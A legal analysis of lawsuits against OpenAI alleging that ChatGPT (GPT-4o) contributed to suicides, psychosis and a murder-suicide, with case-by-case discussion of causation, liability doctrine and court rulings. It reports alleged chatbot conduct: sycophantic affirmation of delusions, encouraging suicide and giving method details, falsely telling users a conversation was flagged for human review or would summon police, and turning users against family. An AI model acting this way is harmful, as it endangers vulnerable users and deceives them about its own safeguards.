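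The Raines have most reason to worry about the causation argument. They allege that the design was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, a standard that allows for other causes, so his earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves. But those thoughts give a jury grounds to doubt that a different chatbot would have saved him. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide. Still, a product's responses matter more when a user has a long history of suicidal thoughts, and the Raines can argue that ChatGPT made a vulnerable boy worse.

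The 100 referrals are good evidence for OpenAI, but they don't contradict much of the Raines' case. Fortune (2025), summarising the original complaint, reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. A hundred referrals are consistent with 377 flagged messages and 1,275 mentions of suicide, and with the Raines' theory that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to mention help and carry on talking. Neither side's figures show what came directly after each referral, so a jury would need the full transcripts to find out.

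The terms of use look like a weaker defense. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that the user misused the product in an unforeseeable way. OpenAI foresaw that people would talk to ChatGPT about suicide, because it had written and revised instructions for those conversations. Its position is awkward because it told users they may not raise the subject but told the model to make them feel heard when they did. The rule on age has a similar problem, since the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16.

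The argument that he got around the safeguards is stronger. His parents describe him doing so in their own suit, and if he gave false reasons for some of his questions, ChatGPT's answers look less like the result of bad design. But the Raines also list "the ease of circumventing those features" among the dangers they say OpenAI failed to disclose. A jury might accept part of each position, because California allows jurors to divide responsibility and reduce the damages accordingly.

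Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, even arguing that Adam had broken its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In his view, OpenAI had also ignored the rushed launch and the two changes to its rules, and had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. OpenAI may have been saving its arguments about the launch and the rule changes, since an answer to a complaint need not rebut everything in detail. The last hours are harder to defer, because general denials about misuse and earlier risk factors don't explain the replies Adam received that night.

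The argument about selective quotation may matter less as the case goes on. In a 17 December 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that the Raine family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

In late February 2026, after the San Francisco Superior Court added *Raine* to the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI told readers to expect more cases. It asked them to "reserve judgment", saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company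 responsible.

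## The seven lawsuits of November 2025 and those of the following winter

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden brought the other three, saying that long conversations with ChatGPT left them believing things that were not true, a condition their lawyers call "AI-related delusional disorder".

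The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame GPT-4o and make the same five claims: strict liability for the design and for missing warnings, negligence on the same two grounds, and a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The bereaved families also claim wrongful death and breaches of criminal law. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center said in Tech Justice Law's announcement of the suits that OpenAI had designed the product "to blur the line between tool and companion".

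The lawyers told the San Francisco Superior Court that, apart from the extra claims and the ages of the two minors, the cases had no "appreciable differences". The cases are alike in their defendants and the model involved, but they differ much more in what went wrong. Some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, and others that it confirmed a delusion. A design change that prevented the first might do little to prevent the second.

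### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died in Texas on 25 July 2025, aged 23, two months after finishing a master's degree in business. His parents' account, in Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), begins in October 2023, when he asked ChatGPT about a search algorithm for a computer science course. The next month he asked how it was going, and it replied that it was "just a computer program" without feelings. In January 2024 he told it that he overthought things and had put off finding a therapist. ChatGPT encouraged him to see one and suggested what he might say.

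That January exchange may help the Shamblins more than anything about the old refusal rule. OpenAI's best defence of its design is that cutting off a distressed user can do harm. But an earlier ChatGPT, months before GPT-4o, referred their son to a professional without cutting him off or posing as his friend. However, a short chat about overthinking doesn't show how that model would have responded to a suicidal man over several hours.

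The parents allege that by late 2024 ChatGPT was writing to him in slang, misspelling words and storing details of his life for later conversations. Around the same time, his family noticed that he had stopped cooking and no longer wanted to go to the gym with his father. A doctor prescribed antidepressants that December. In July 2025 he wrote that he had been using AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night, and had spoken more with AI than with people over the past month. OpenAI will want to know which other apps he used, since he wrote "apps" and the lawyers themselves refer to "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT".

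The parents have fairly specific evidence that ChatGPT turned him against them. After his mother called about jobs at his uncle's company, he told ChatGPT that he had panicked before picking up. ChatGPT said the panic was his body remembering "the old tone, the judgment, the eggshells". His lawyers say that nothing he had told it before suggested trouble with his parents, and they reproduce affectionate messages between him and his parents, some only weeks old. The messages don't prove that he never felt judged, and he had described the panic before ChatGPT explained it. But ChatGPT came up with the explanation itself, and a friend who knew as little would probably have asked him a question first.

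He had also told his parents in August 2023, before he used ChatGPT, that he had considered suicide in high school. The lawyers include this to show that he could confide in his family. OpenAI will presumably use it to argue that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, as it did with Adam Raine's history.

According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, ChatGPT mostly affirmed what he wrote on his last night as he prepared to die, and at one point told him, "I'm not here to stop you". It first gave him a hotline number after about four and a half hours. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* adds that ChatGPT repeatedly asked him whether it was time yet.

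OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations doesn't fit this sequence very well. In OpenAI's example, the chatbot mentions a hotline early and breaks the rules later, but here it mentioned the hotline late. One possible explanation is that stored memories and nearly two years of earlier chats shaped the conversation from the start, but establishing that would take expert evidence.

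### The other three deaths

Amaurie Lacey, of Georgia, died on 2 June 2025, aged 17. Fortune reported that he had turned to ChatGPT for help. His father, Cedric, alleges that Amaurie withdrew from other people and activities over a period of weeks, and that ChatGPT then gave him explicit instructions, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Of the seven suits, this is the most similar to *Raine*, because both involve a minor's growing dependence on ChatGPT and an alleged answer that would have broken any version of OpenAI's rules.

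Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, died in August 2025 after months of conversations about suicide. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother Karen alleges that ChatGPT had told him that if he described an imminent plan, the chat would go to people who could send the police. This allegation does not appear in *Raine*. On the day he died, Joshua spent hours describing such a plan, but nobody came because the system ChatGPT had described did not exist.

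If the transcripts confirm this, the warning claim in *Enneking* is unusually strong. The Raines have to argue that they would have noticed a general warning about dependence and acted on it. Karen Enneking can argue that her son relied on a specific false statement about a safety feature, and that OpenAI needed only to tell users that nobody was watching. OpenAI does tell users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, but it would have a hard time persuading a jury with that clause when the false statement was about ChatGPT itself.

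Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, was one of the earliest users of ChatGPT and had no trouble with it at first. His wife, Kate Fox, says that changed with GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes how he came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics, and how the messages turned to AI deities and then to symbols and gibberish. When he tried to stop at her urging, he had withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown in which he recognised neither himself nor her. He was involuntarily committed, came home, had a second crisis, and died after a behavioural health centre released him.

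His case involves both kinds of harm, a delusion and a death, but the link between them is the least direct of the four. He had tried to give up ChatGPT, and two sets of professionals had seen him. OpenAI can argue that the decisions to release him came between its product and his death. Fox would likely reply that a company whose product causes a breakdown should foresee that treatment may fail.

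### Criminal statutes in a civil suit

The four bereaved families also plead negligence *per se*, which lets them use a criminal statute as the standard of care. California law presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute exists to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. The families don't need a criminal conviction, and the civil standard of proof applies.

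All four families invoke section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. They should easily meet the last two conditions, since the statute plainly exists to protect people at risk of suicide. It will be harder to prove that anyone acted deliberately. ChatGPT can't commit a crime, so the families have to show that OpenAI or Altman deliberately encouraged these deaths. But they argue that OpenAI wanted people to keep talking and disregarded the danger, which is an accusation of recklessness, not deliberate encouragement. OpenAI also has no obvious motive to encourage its users' suicides, since it profits from their attention.

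The Shamblins have a way around the problem because they alone also cite section 192(b), on involuntary manslaughter, which covers unintentional killings that result from gross carelessness. Tech Justice Law calls them the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter, and explains that the accusation supports their negligence *per se* claim. Lanier Law Firm's *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit* lists manslaughter and the encouragement of suicide as separate counts.

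It isn't clear that citing section 192(b), which covers involuntary manslaughter, helps the plaintiffs much in court. They would have to prove gross carelessness, when ordinary carelessness is enough to win a negligence claim. The accusation may be more useful in supporting punitive damages or in settlement talks, since few chief executives would want their names linked to manslaughter.

Section 401 fits some of the cases better than others. In *Shamblin*, *Lacey* and *Enneking*, the families cite messages that they say encouraged suicide or gave instructions for it. In *Fox*, the lawyers told the court they were relying on section 401, but Tech Justice Law omits it from its own list of Fox's claims. Tech Justice Law's account of Ceccanti's decline also includes no message urging him to die.

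### Allan Brooks and the theory of everything

Allan Brooks, 48, had founded a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, and had no history of mental illness. The account in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) is about mathematics and does not mention suicide.

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms, and it did so correctly. He then remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "an incredibly insightful way to put it". Over the following weeks he and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers emerge over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". Within a week it had also urged him to buy a subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

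He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by his lawyers' count. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". It also denied being stuck in a role-playing loop when he asked about that. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, and helped him write warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. When nobody replied, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, neglected his work and forgot to eat.

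It ended when he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". ChatGPT eventually wrote that it had reinforced a false narrative, then falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI later confirmed that users can't trigger a human review that way. Karen Enneking describes the same kind of false assurance, with worse consequences.

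Brooks alleges that the defect was sycophancy, meaning that the model agreed with him because people like agreement. OpenAI's rules on self-harm would not have helped him, since he never raised the subject. His lawyers can point to a specific training decision. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". The Raines have nothing nearly as concrete on how GPT-4o acquired its manner.

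But OpenAI withdrew that update in April, and Brooks did not ask about pi until May. His lawyers say the "purported rollback" did not stop what happened to him. That could mean the rollback failed, or that GPT-4o was too agreeable even without the update. The second explanation seems more likely to merit a trial, because the rollback would then be evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem and fixed only the worst of it.

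Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own tools for detecting this sort of behaviour on one long conversation with Brooks, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The tools flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. Without the rates for ordinary chats, it is hard to say how unusual these figures are. They help Brooks's case mainly by showing that a tool for spotting the problem existed, which is some evidence that a safer design was feasible.

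Gemini's answer helps him less than it seems to, because Gemini assessed the theory without weeks of earlier conversation about it. ChatGPT might have said much the same in a new conversation with its memory off. But that suggests a remedy, and the lawyers could ask why OpenAI didn't have a second model, without the history, check what ChatGPT was telling him.

The medical part of the complaint is weaker. The lawyers rely on "aberrant salience", the tendency of people with psychosis to see great significance in neutral things, which they link to disturbed dopamine signalling. They say chatbots may produce this disturbance, but the paper they cite for that claim dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. The psychiatric research describes what a delusion is but does not establish whether a chatbot can cause one in a healthy person. The lawyers concede that the scope and prevalence of the condition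 need more research. Even the background reading in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) includes a WIRED article headlined "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis At All".

Brooks has some advantages over the bereaved families. He can testify about what he believed and why, and nobody has to guess what a different answer would have done, because one from Gemini ended his belief. But he claims emotional, financial and reputational harm, which courts have traditionally been more cautious about compensating when the plaintiff has suffered no physical injury.

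He also faces OpenAI's terms of use, which require arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. His lawyers argue that the terms are void because users accept them by clicking a large black button under a faint line of text. Zane Shamblin's parents can at least say that they never agreed to the terms themselves.

Brooks seeks an injunction that would require OpenAI to warn users about dependence, undergo outside audits, disclose its safety testing every year and alert emergency contacts when a user expresses delusional beliefs. The injunction would also prohibit "false and misleading advice". No existing language model could meet that last requirement, and the alerts would require OpenAI to distinguish a delusion from an eccentric idea, then notify the user's family.

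### Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden

Jacob Irwin, 30, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum, had used ChatGPT for code since 2023. In April 2025 he began discussing physics with it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for Irwin, describes how ChatGPT's praise convinced him that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. When a talk with his mother steadied him, ChatGPT told him that she looked at him "like you were still 12". On 21 and 22 May he sent it 1,460 messages.

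He had no psychiatric history when his mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May. He was in and out of psychiatric hospitals until late August. His lawyers count 63 days in hospital, but the admission dates they give add up to 57 at most. He became aggressive towards his mother, which his family had never seen before, and later lost his home.

Irwin has the best single document on causation in the group. A psychiatrist who saw him in June diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". His conversations about physics also began in April, around the time of the sycophantic update, so OpenAI's admission fits his case better than Brooks's. OpenAI could still argue that the illness came first, since a man in a manic state who has not slept for days may send hundreds of messages to anything that responds. He had also had a painful breakup the previous December.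 The message logs should help by showing whether ChatGPT's praise or his strange ideas came first.

Hannah Madden, 32, alleges delusions and suicidal thoughts. Parts of her story also appear in Brooks's complaint, including passages in which ChatGPT tells the user to leave a job, take on debt and avoid professionals, including the police. The lawyers seem to have reused text they had written for her, since they describe Brooks's loss of "her job and apartment" and call him "Allan Madden" in the final demands. A judge will let them correct these errors, but OpenAI could use the errors to argue that the suits come from a template and that each plaintiff's injuries must be proved separately.

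### OpenAI's response and its count of users in crisis

OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the company has since described ChatGPT in the coordinated proceeding as "a software-based service". That description would help it escape product liability altogether.

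OpenAI made its most damaging statement to any of the seven plaintiffs before they sued. Brooks had written to the company's support desk, and after several automated replies a support agent told him that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". OpenAI can say that the agent was sympathising with a customer and had investigated nothing. A jury may still give the sentence some weight, because it is much franker than the company's public statements.

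On 27 October 2025, ten days before the suits, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. Brooks's lawyers quote two of them. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users showed signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That makes roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second. (The lawyers have probably blurred the first category, since it would be odd for a group that included everyone with acute suicidal thoughts to be half the size of the second.)

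The plaintiffs treat the figures as proof that the danger is large and foreseeable. OpenAI stressed that such conversations are rare and presented the estimates as part of its work to improve ChatGPT's answers. Neither percentage measures how many people ChatGPT made worse. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with 800 million weekly users would have many users in crisis even if it harmed none of them.

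The estimates make it hard for OpenAI to argue that these conversations are impossible to recognise, although software that estimates a total may be too inaccurate to act on in a single case. They are poor evidence of what the company knew in time to help these seven people, because all the deaths and hospital stays in the November suits came before the estimates. They will be much more important for anyone harmed after October 2025.

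### The winter filings

The individual suits of January 2026 fall into the same groups. Austin Gordon's mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, while Darian DeCruise and John Jacquez blame it for psychosis.

Unlike Brooks and Irwin, Jacquez had lived with a mental illness for years before his breakdown, so OpenAI can argue that the illness explains it. But a defendant is generally liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable. Jacquez's history also helps his claim that OpenAI failed to warn him, because it gave him good reason to heed a notice that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, and he says he would have. Such a notice would have meant little to Brooks, who had no reason to think it applied to him.

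More suits were likely from the start. In November the two legal groups told the court they were already investigating dozens of other possible claims.

### The "core safety mission", again

The lawyers for Shamblin, Brooks and Irwin repeat word for word the Raines' accusation that OpenAI, Inc. betrayed its "core safety mission". The Tech Justice Law Project helped write the original Raine complaint before it left that case, and evidently carried the wording over. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of how important the mission is to each new plaintiff.

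The complaints describe the purpose of the nonprofit's Model Spec differently. Irwin's says it was "designed to prevent the very harms at issue". Shamblin's says prevention "should have been" its purpose, and Brooks's gives it no purpose. The Raines' lawyers had removed similar praise of the Model Spec in October, after deciding to blame it. The seven suits seem to have been drafted while that argument was still changing.

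Brooks's lawyers discuss the mission in the most depth. They quote OpenAI's promises to benefit "all of humanity" and to put its duty to humanity first, and add that it had "pledged that safety would be paramount". They focus mainly on control, arguing that the profit cap, the independent board and the nonprofit's authority once protected the mission, and that the restructuring Altman proposed in December 2024 would remove all three. They acknowledge in a footnote, however, that the nonprofit would keep control under the deal announced in October 2025.

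None of Brooks's five claims relies on OpenAI's mission. The fraud part of the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law rests on OpenAI's marketing of GPT-4o as safe. Tech Justice Law's public summaries of the four death cases don't mention the mission either, but they all mention inadequate safety testing.

In Brooks's complaint, the lawyers use "safely" only when they set out and apply the consumer-expectation test for a design defect, never in connection with OpenAI's mission.

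## The Soelberg and Adams lawsuits: a killing and a suicide

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking with GPT-4o, whose responses had supported his belief that she was spying on him. Adams never used ChatGPT. Her estate and his each sued OpenAI that December.

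In the earlier suits, the person ChatGPT allegedly harmed was its user. Adams's estate must instead show that OpenAI is responsible for what a user did to someone else. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports the estate's claim that no earlier case against an AI company had alleged harm to a third party.

### What ChatGPT told Soelberg

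Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry. His mental health declined in 2018, according to his estate. He divorced, moved in with his mother and developed a drinking problem. He began talking to GPT-4o in early 2025.

Soelberg made much of the evidence public by posting several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his chats. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill, affirmed his suspicion that people were conspiring against him, and said he had a divine purpose. He and the chatbot also professed love for each other.

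The most important evidence in the Adams case may be an exchange about a printer. Soelberg was disturbed that the printer in his mother's home office blinked. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, ChatGPT told him that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew about it. If the transcript confirms this, ChatGPT turned his worry about a machine into an accusation against her. The other main example is weaker because Soelberg himself came up with the idea that Adams and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. ChatGPT then fitted it into a larger assassination plot.

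At one point Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation. It put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero", according to Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate. OpenAI will find this exchange hard to defend, because he was right to ask and ChatGPT could easily have referred him to a doctor.

Collins and colleagues found no conversation in the public chats specifically about Soelberg killing his mother or himself. On Hagens Berman's page about the case, Soelberg's lawyers write that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" him to do both. The best-known sentence from their complaint makes a narrower claim, that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. The unpublished chats could show which description is right, but Adams's estate says OpenAI has declined to give it the full history.

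### Two estates, two courts

| Subject | Adams's suit | Soelberg's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* |
| Who is suing | The bank, as executor of her estate | Emily Lyons, as administrator of his estate |
| Law firm | Edelson | Hagens Berman |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court, in JCCP 5431 | US District Court, Northern District of California |
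| Filing date | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies, Altman, Microsoft, 20 unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies, Altman, 20 unnamed employees and investors |
| Death at the centre of the case | Soelberg's killing of his mother | Soelberg's suicide |

According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the two estates bring the same seven claims that the Raines brought. Both also want punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT.

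Adams's lawyers argue that ChatGPT "put a target on the back" of an elderly woman. They blame a change in OpenAI's instructions, alleging that the company stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises and told it to keep conversations going when danger arose. The allegation about false premises fits this case better than the self-harm rule that the Raines focus on, since the public chats contain no discussion of suicide. A rule against accepting false premises has limits, because a chatbot often can't tell whether a user's mother really is hostile to him. But ChatGPT could have challenged Soelberg's belief that names on soda cans were threats from his enemies, which it also allegedly encouraged.

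Soelberg's lawyers emphasise the combination of memory and sycophancy more, and say that ChatGPT soon began suggesting new delusions. They list six design defects, including a failure to recognise patterns of paranoid psychosis and the lack of an automatic stop when a conversation endangers an identifiable third party. The claim about the missing stop seems to belong in the mother's case, which shows how closely the two suits overlap.

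A jury may also not want to compensate Soelberg's estate, because he killed his mother. The estate's lawyers answer that neither death would have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT.

California juries can divide responsibility, which gives OpenAI a reason to blame Soelberg in both cases. In his estate's suit, any share of fault the jury assigns to him reduces the award. In Adams's, OpenAI could still have to pay all of the economic losses, but only its own share of losses such as companionship. The economic losses from the death of an 83-year-old are probably small, so most of the compensation would shrink as the jury's view of Soelberg's guilt grew. (This assumes that California law governs two deaths in Connecticut, as both estates seem to.)

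### Why Adams's estate sued Microsoft

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest corporate partner, but it did not build GPT-4o. Adams's estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous ChatGPT "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Collins and colleagues describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft. The company did not immediately respond to their request for comment. Edelson, the estate's law firm, includes Microsoft in its title for the case.

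Investing in a company does not normally make the investor liable for its products. But California extends strict liability beyond manufacturers to sellers, distributors and sometimes other businesses that profit from a product and have real influence over how it reaches the public. Microsoft's alleged approval of the launch is therefore the most important part of the case against it. The estate has a serious argument if Microsoft could have stopped or delayed the launch, but Microsoft looks much more like an investor if its approval was a formality.

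A negligence claim against Microsoft would also require proof that it knew what the testing had left out. Microsoft could have known that the review was short without knowing that the product might feed a user's paranoia. Soelberg's estate sued 18 days later and left Microsoft out, perhaps because its lawyers thought Microsoft's knowledge would be difficult to prove.

### A duty to someone who never used the product

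Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025) describes the liability of AI developers for other people's violence as a novel question, but part of it is fairly old. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let people in one car sue the manufacturer of another car that had hit them, allegedly because of a defect. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a different one. Adams's lawyers similarly write that she "had no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see".

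So if ChatGPT is a product, the fact that Adams never used it shouldn't defeat her estate's design claim. But the car in *Elmore* hit people directly, whereas ChatGPT could harm Adams only through her son, which is a new difficulty for the estate.

The same difficulty affects the negligence claim. In California, people generally owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers, but they usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The main exceptions are when the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, or helped create the danger. OpenAI would presumably say that it merely failed to stop Soelberg. The estate answers that ChatGPT helped make him dangerous. This seems to describe its allegations better, since the complaint is mostly about what ChatGPT wrote and only partly about what it failed to do.

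In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's best-known case on special relationships, the state's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against an identifiable victim. OpenAI might be compared to a therapist because of the fake clinical evaluation and because Soelberg's estate accuses the company of practising psychology without a licence. But unless the unpublished chats contain a threat of that kind, even a real therapist might have escaped liability for failing to protect Adams.

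The warning claim has a different weakness, because Adams would not have seen a warning in ChatGPT and her son might have dismissed one as part of the conspiracy. Her estate probably has to argue that a public warning would have alerted her or other relatives to what long conversations with ChatGPT can do to a paranoid person. That is possible but more speculative than the warning claims of plaintiffs who used ChatGPT themselves.

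### Whether Soelberg's crime breaks the chain of causation

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later event was so unforeseeable that the law treats it as the real cause of the harm. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause, and a defendant could plausibly argue that a deliberate killing is one. In California, the defendant must prove that it did not know and could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to commit this kind of act in the situation it created.

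Courts ruled differently in two older cases. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to win it forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest invited reckless driving. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court applying Kentucky law refused to hold makers of violent video games and other media responsible for a school shooting. It found the teenage shooter's reaction to their products too unusual for them to have foreseen.

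Adams's case has something in common with each. Soelberg's response was far more extreme than a teenager's driving, and most people who hold paranoid beliefs never kill anyone. But the companies in *Meow Media* sold the same material to everyone and said nothing about the boy's classmates, while ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg over months that Adams was his enemy.

OpenAI has said little about the merits. When Adams's estate sued, the company called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. It added that it had expanded access to crisis hotlines and now routed sensitive conversations to safer models.

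OpenAI may make arguments similar to those it has made in another case. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" available across the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI later asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

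The first of these defences would not work well against Adams's estate, because the claim that a printer was spying on Soelberg was not a fact available across the internet. The second would work better. If Soelberg never mentioned hurting his mother, OpenAI can say it had no way to know he would, and the estate would have to show that a paranoid man's fixation on a named relative was enough warning.

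Other plaintiffs have since sued over harm to third parties. In April 2026 a woman who says a ChatGPT user harassed her filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that begins with negligent entrustment, a theory Adams's estate did not use. Negligent entrustment means supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier knows, or should know, is unfit to use it. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September, 30 new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had brought the total above 50. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote her a plan to murder him.

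Each publicised case makes the next one easier to foresee, so later plaintiffs have an advantage over Adams's estate. But the Florida shooting happened four months before her death, and if OpenAI knew by August 2025 that the gunman had used ChatGPT, the estate's lawyers could cite the shooting as notice of the risk.

### The federal ruling of April 2026

On 10 March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Soelberg's case, or to pause it until the state courts had dealt with Adams's. It argued that a second case would waste court resources and split one dispute, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of shopping for a favourable court and trying to recover twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked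 murder-suicide*.

Federal courts normally have to decide the cases before them. OpenAI relied on an exception from *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), which lets a federal judge defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, Soelberg's estate opposed the motion, arguing that the cases were not parallel.

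Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused the request on 13 April in a five-page order. His main reason was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. A jury in Adams's case might find that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that led to violence against someone else, but that would not settle whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Seeborg also noted that failure to warn depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and that it may have known about the risk of violence to others or the risk of suicide, but not both.

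The other factors didn't favour OpenAI either. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg thought duplicate proceedings were common and federal courts were well able to handle product-liability claims. He wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer to the state court, when the doctrine only permits him to defer.

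Seeborg's reasoning on warnings may help OpenAI in the case brought by Adams's estate. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about what the company knew concerns danger to users, such as its scores on self-harm tests and its admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations. If violence towards others is a separate risk, the estate needs separate proof that OpenAI knew or could have known of it.

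The ruling also means that different rules of evidence apply to the two cases. OpenAI released GPT-5, designed partly to reduce sycophancy, on 7 August 2025, days after the deaths. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, though they may allow it if the defendant denies that the improvement was feasible. California courts allow it in strict-liability cases. Adams's lawyers may therefore be able to show a jury what OpenAI changed, even if Soelberg's cannot.

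Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or whether ChatGPT caused either death. Hagens Berman correctly lists the outcome as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but readers could mistake this for a ruling that the claims are legally adequate. OpenAI had not raised that question and had instead asked the court to abstain. As of November 2026, the firm's timeline showed no later ruling on dismissal. It now lists William H. Orrick as the assigned judge, so Seeborg has probably handed the case over.

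### OpenAI's safety commitments in the two suits

Of the suits pending in February 2026, these two were the first filed after Altman signed the tax return that omitted "safely" from the mission statement. Their lawyers could therefore have quoted the deletion, but press accounts of the complaints mention neither the return nor the mission statement. They describe accusations that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its own safety procedures before launching GPT-4o.

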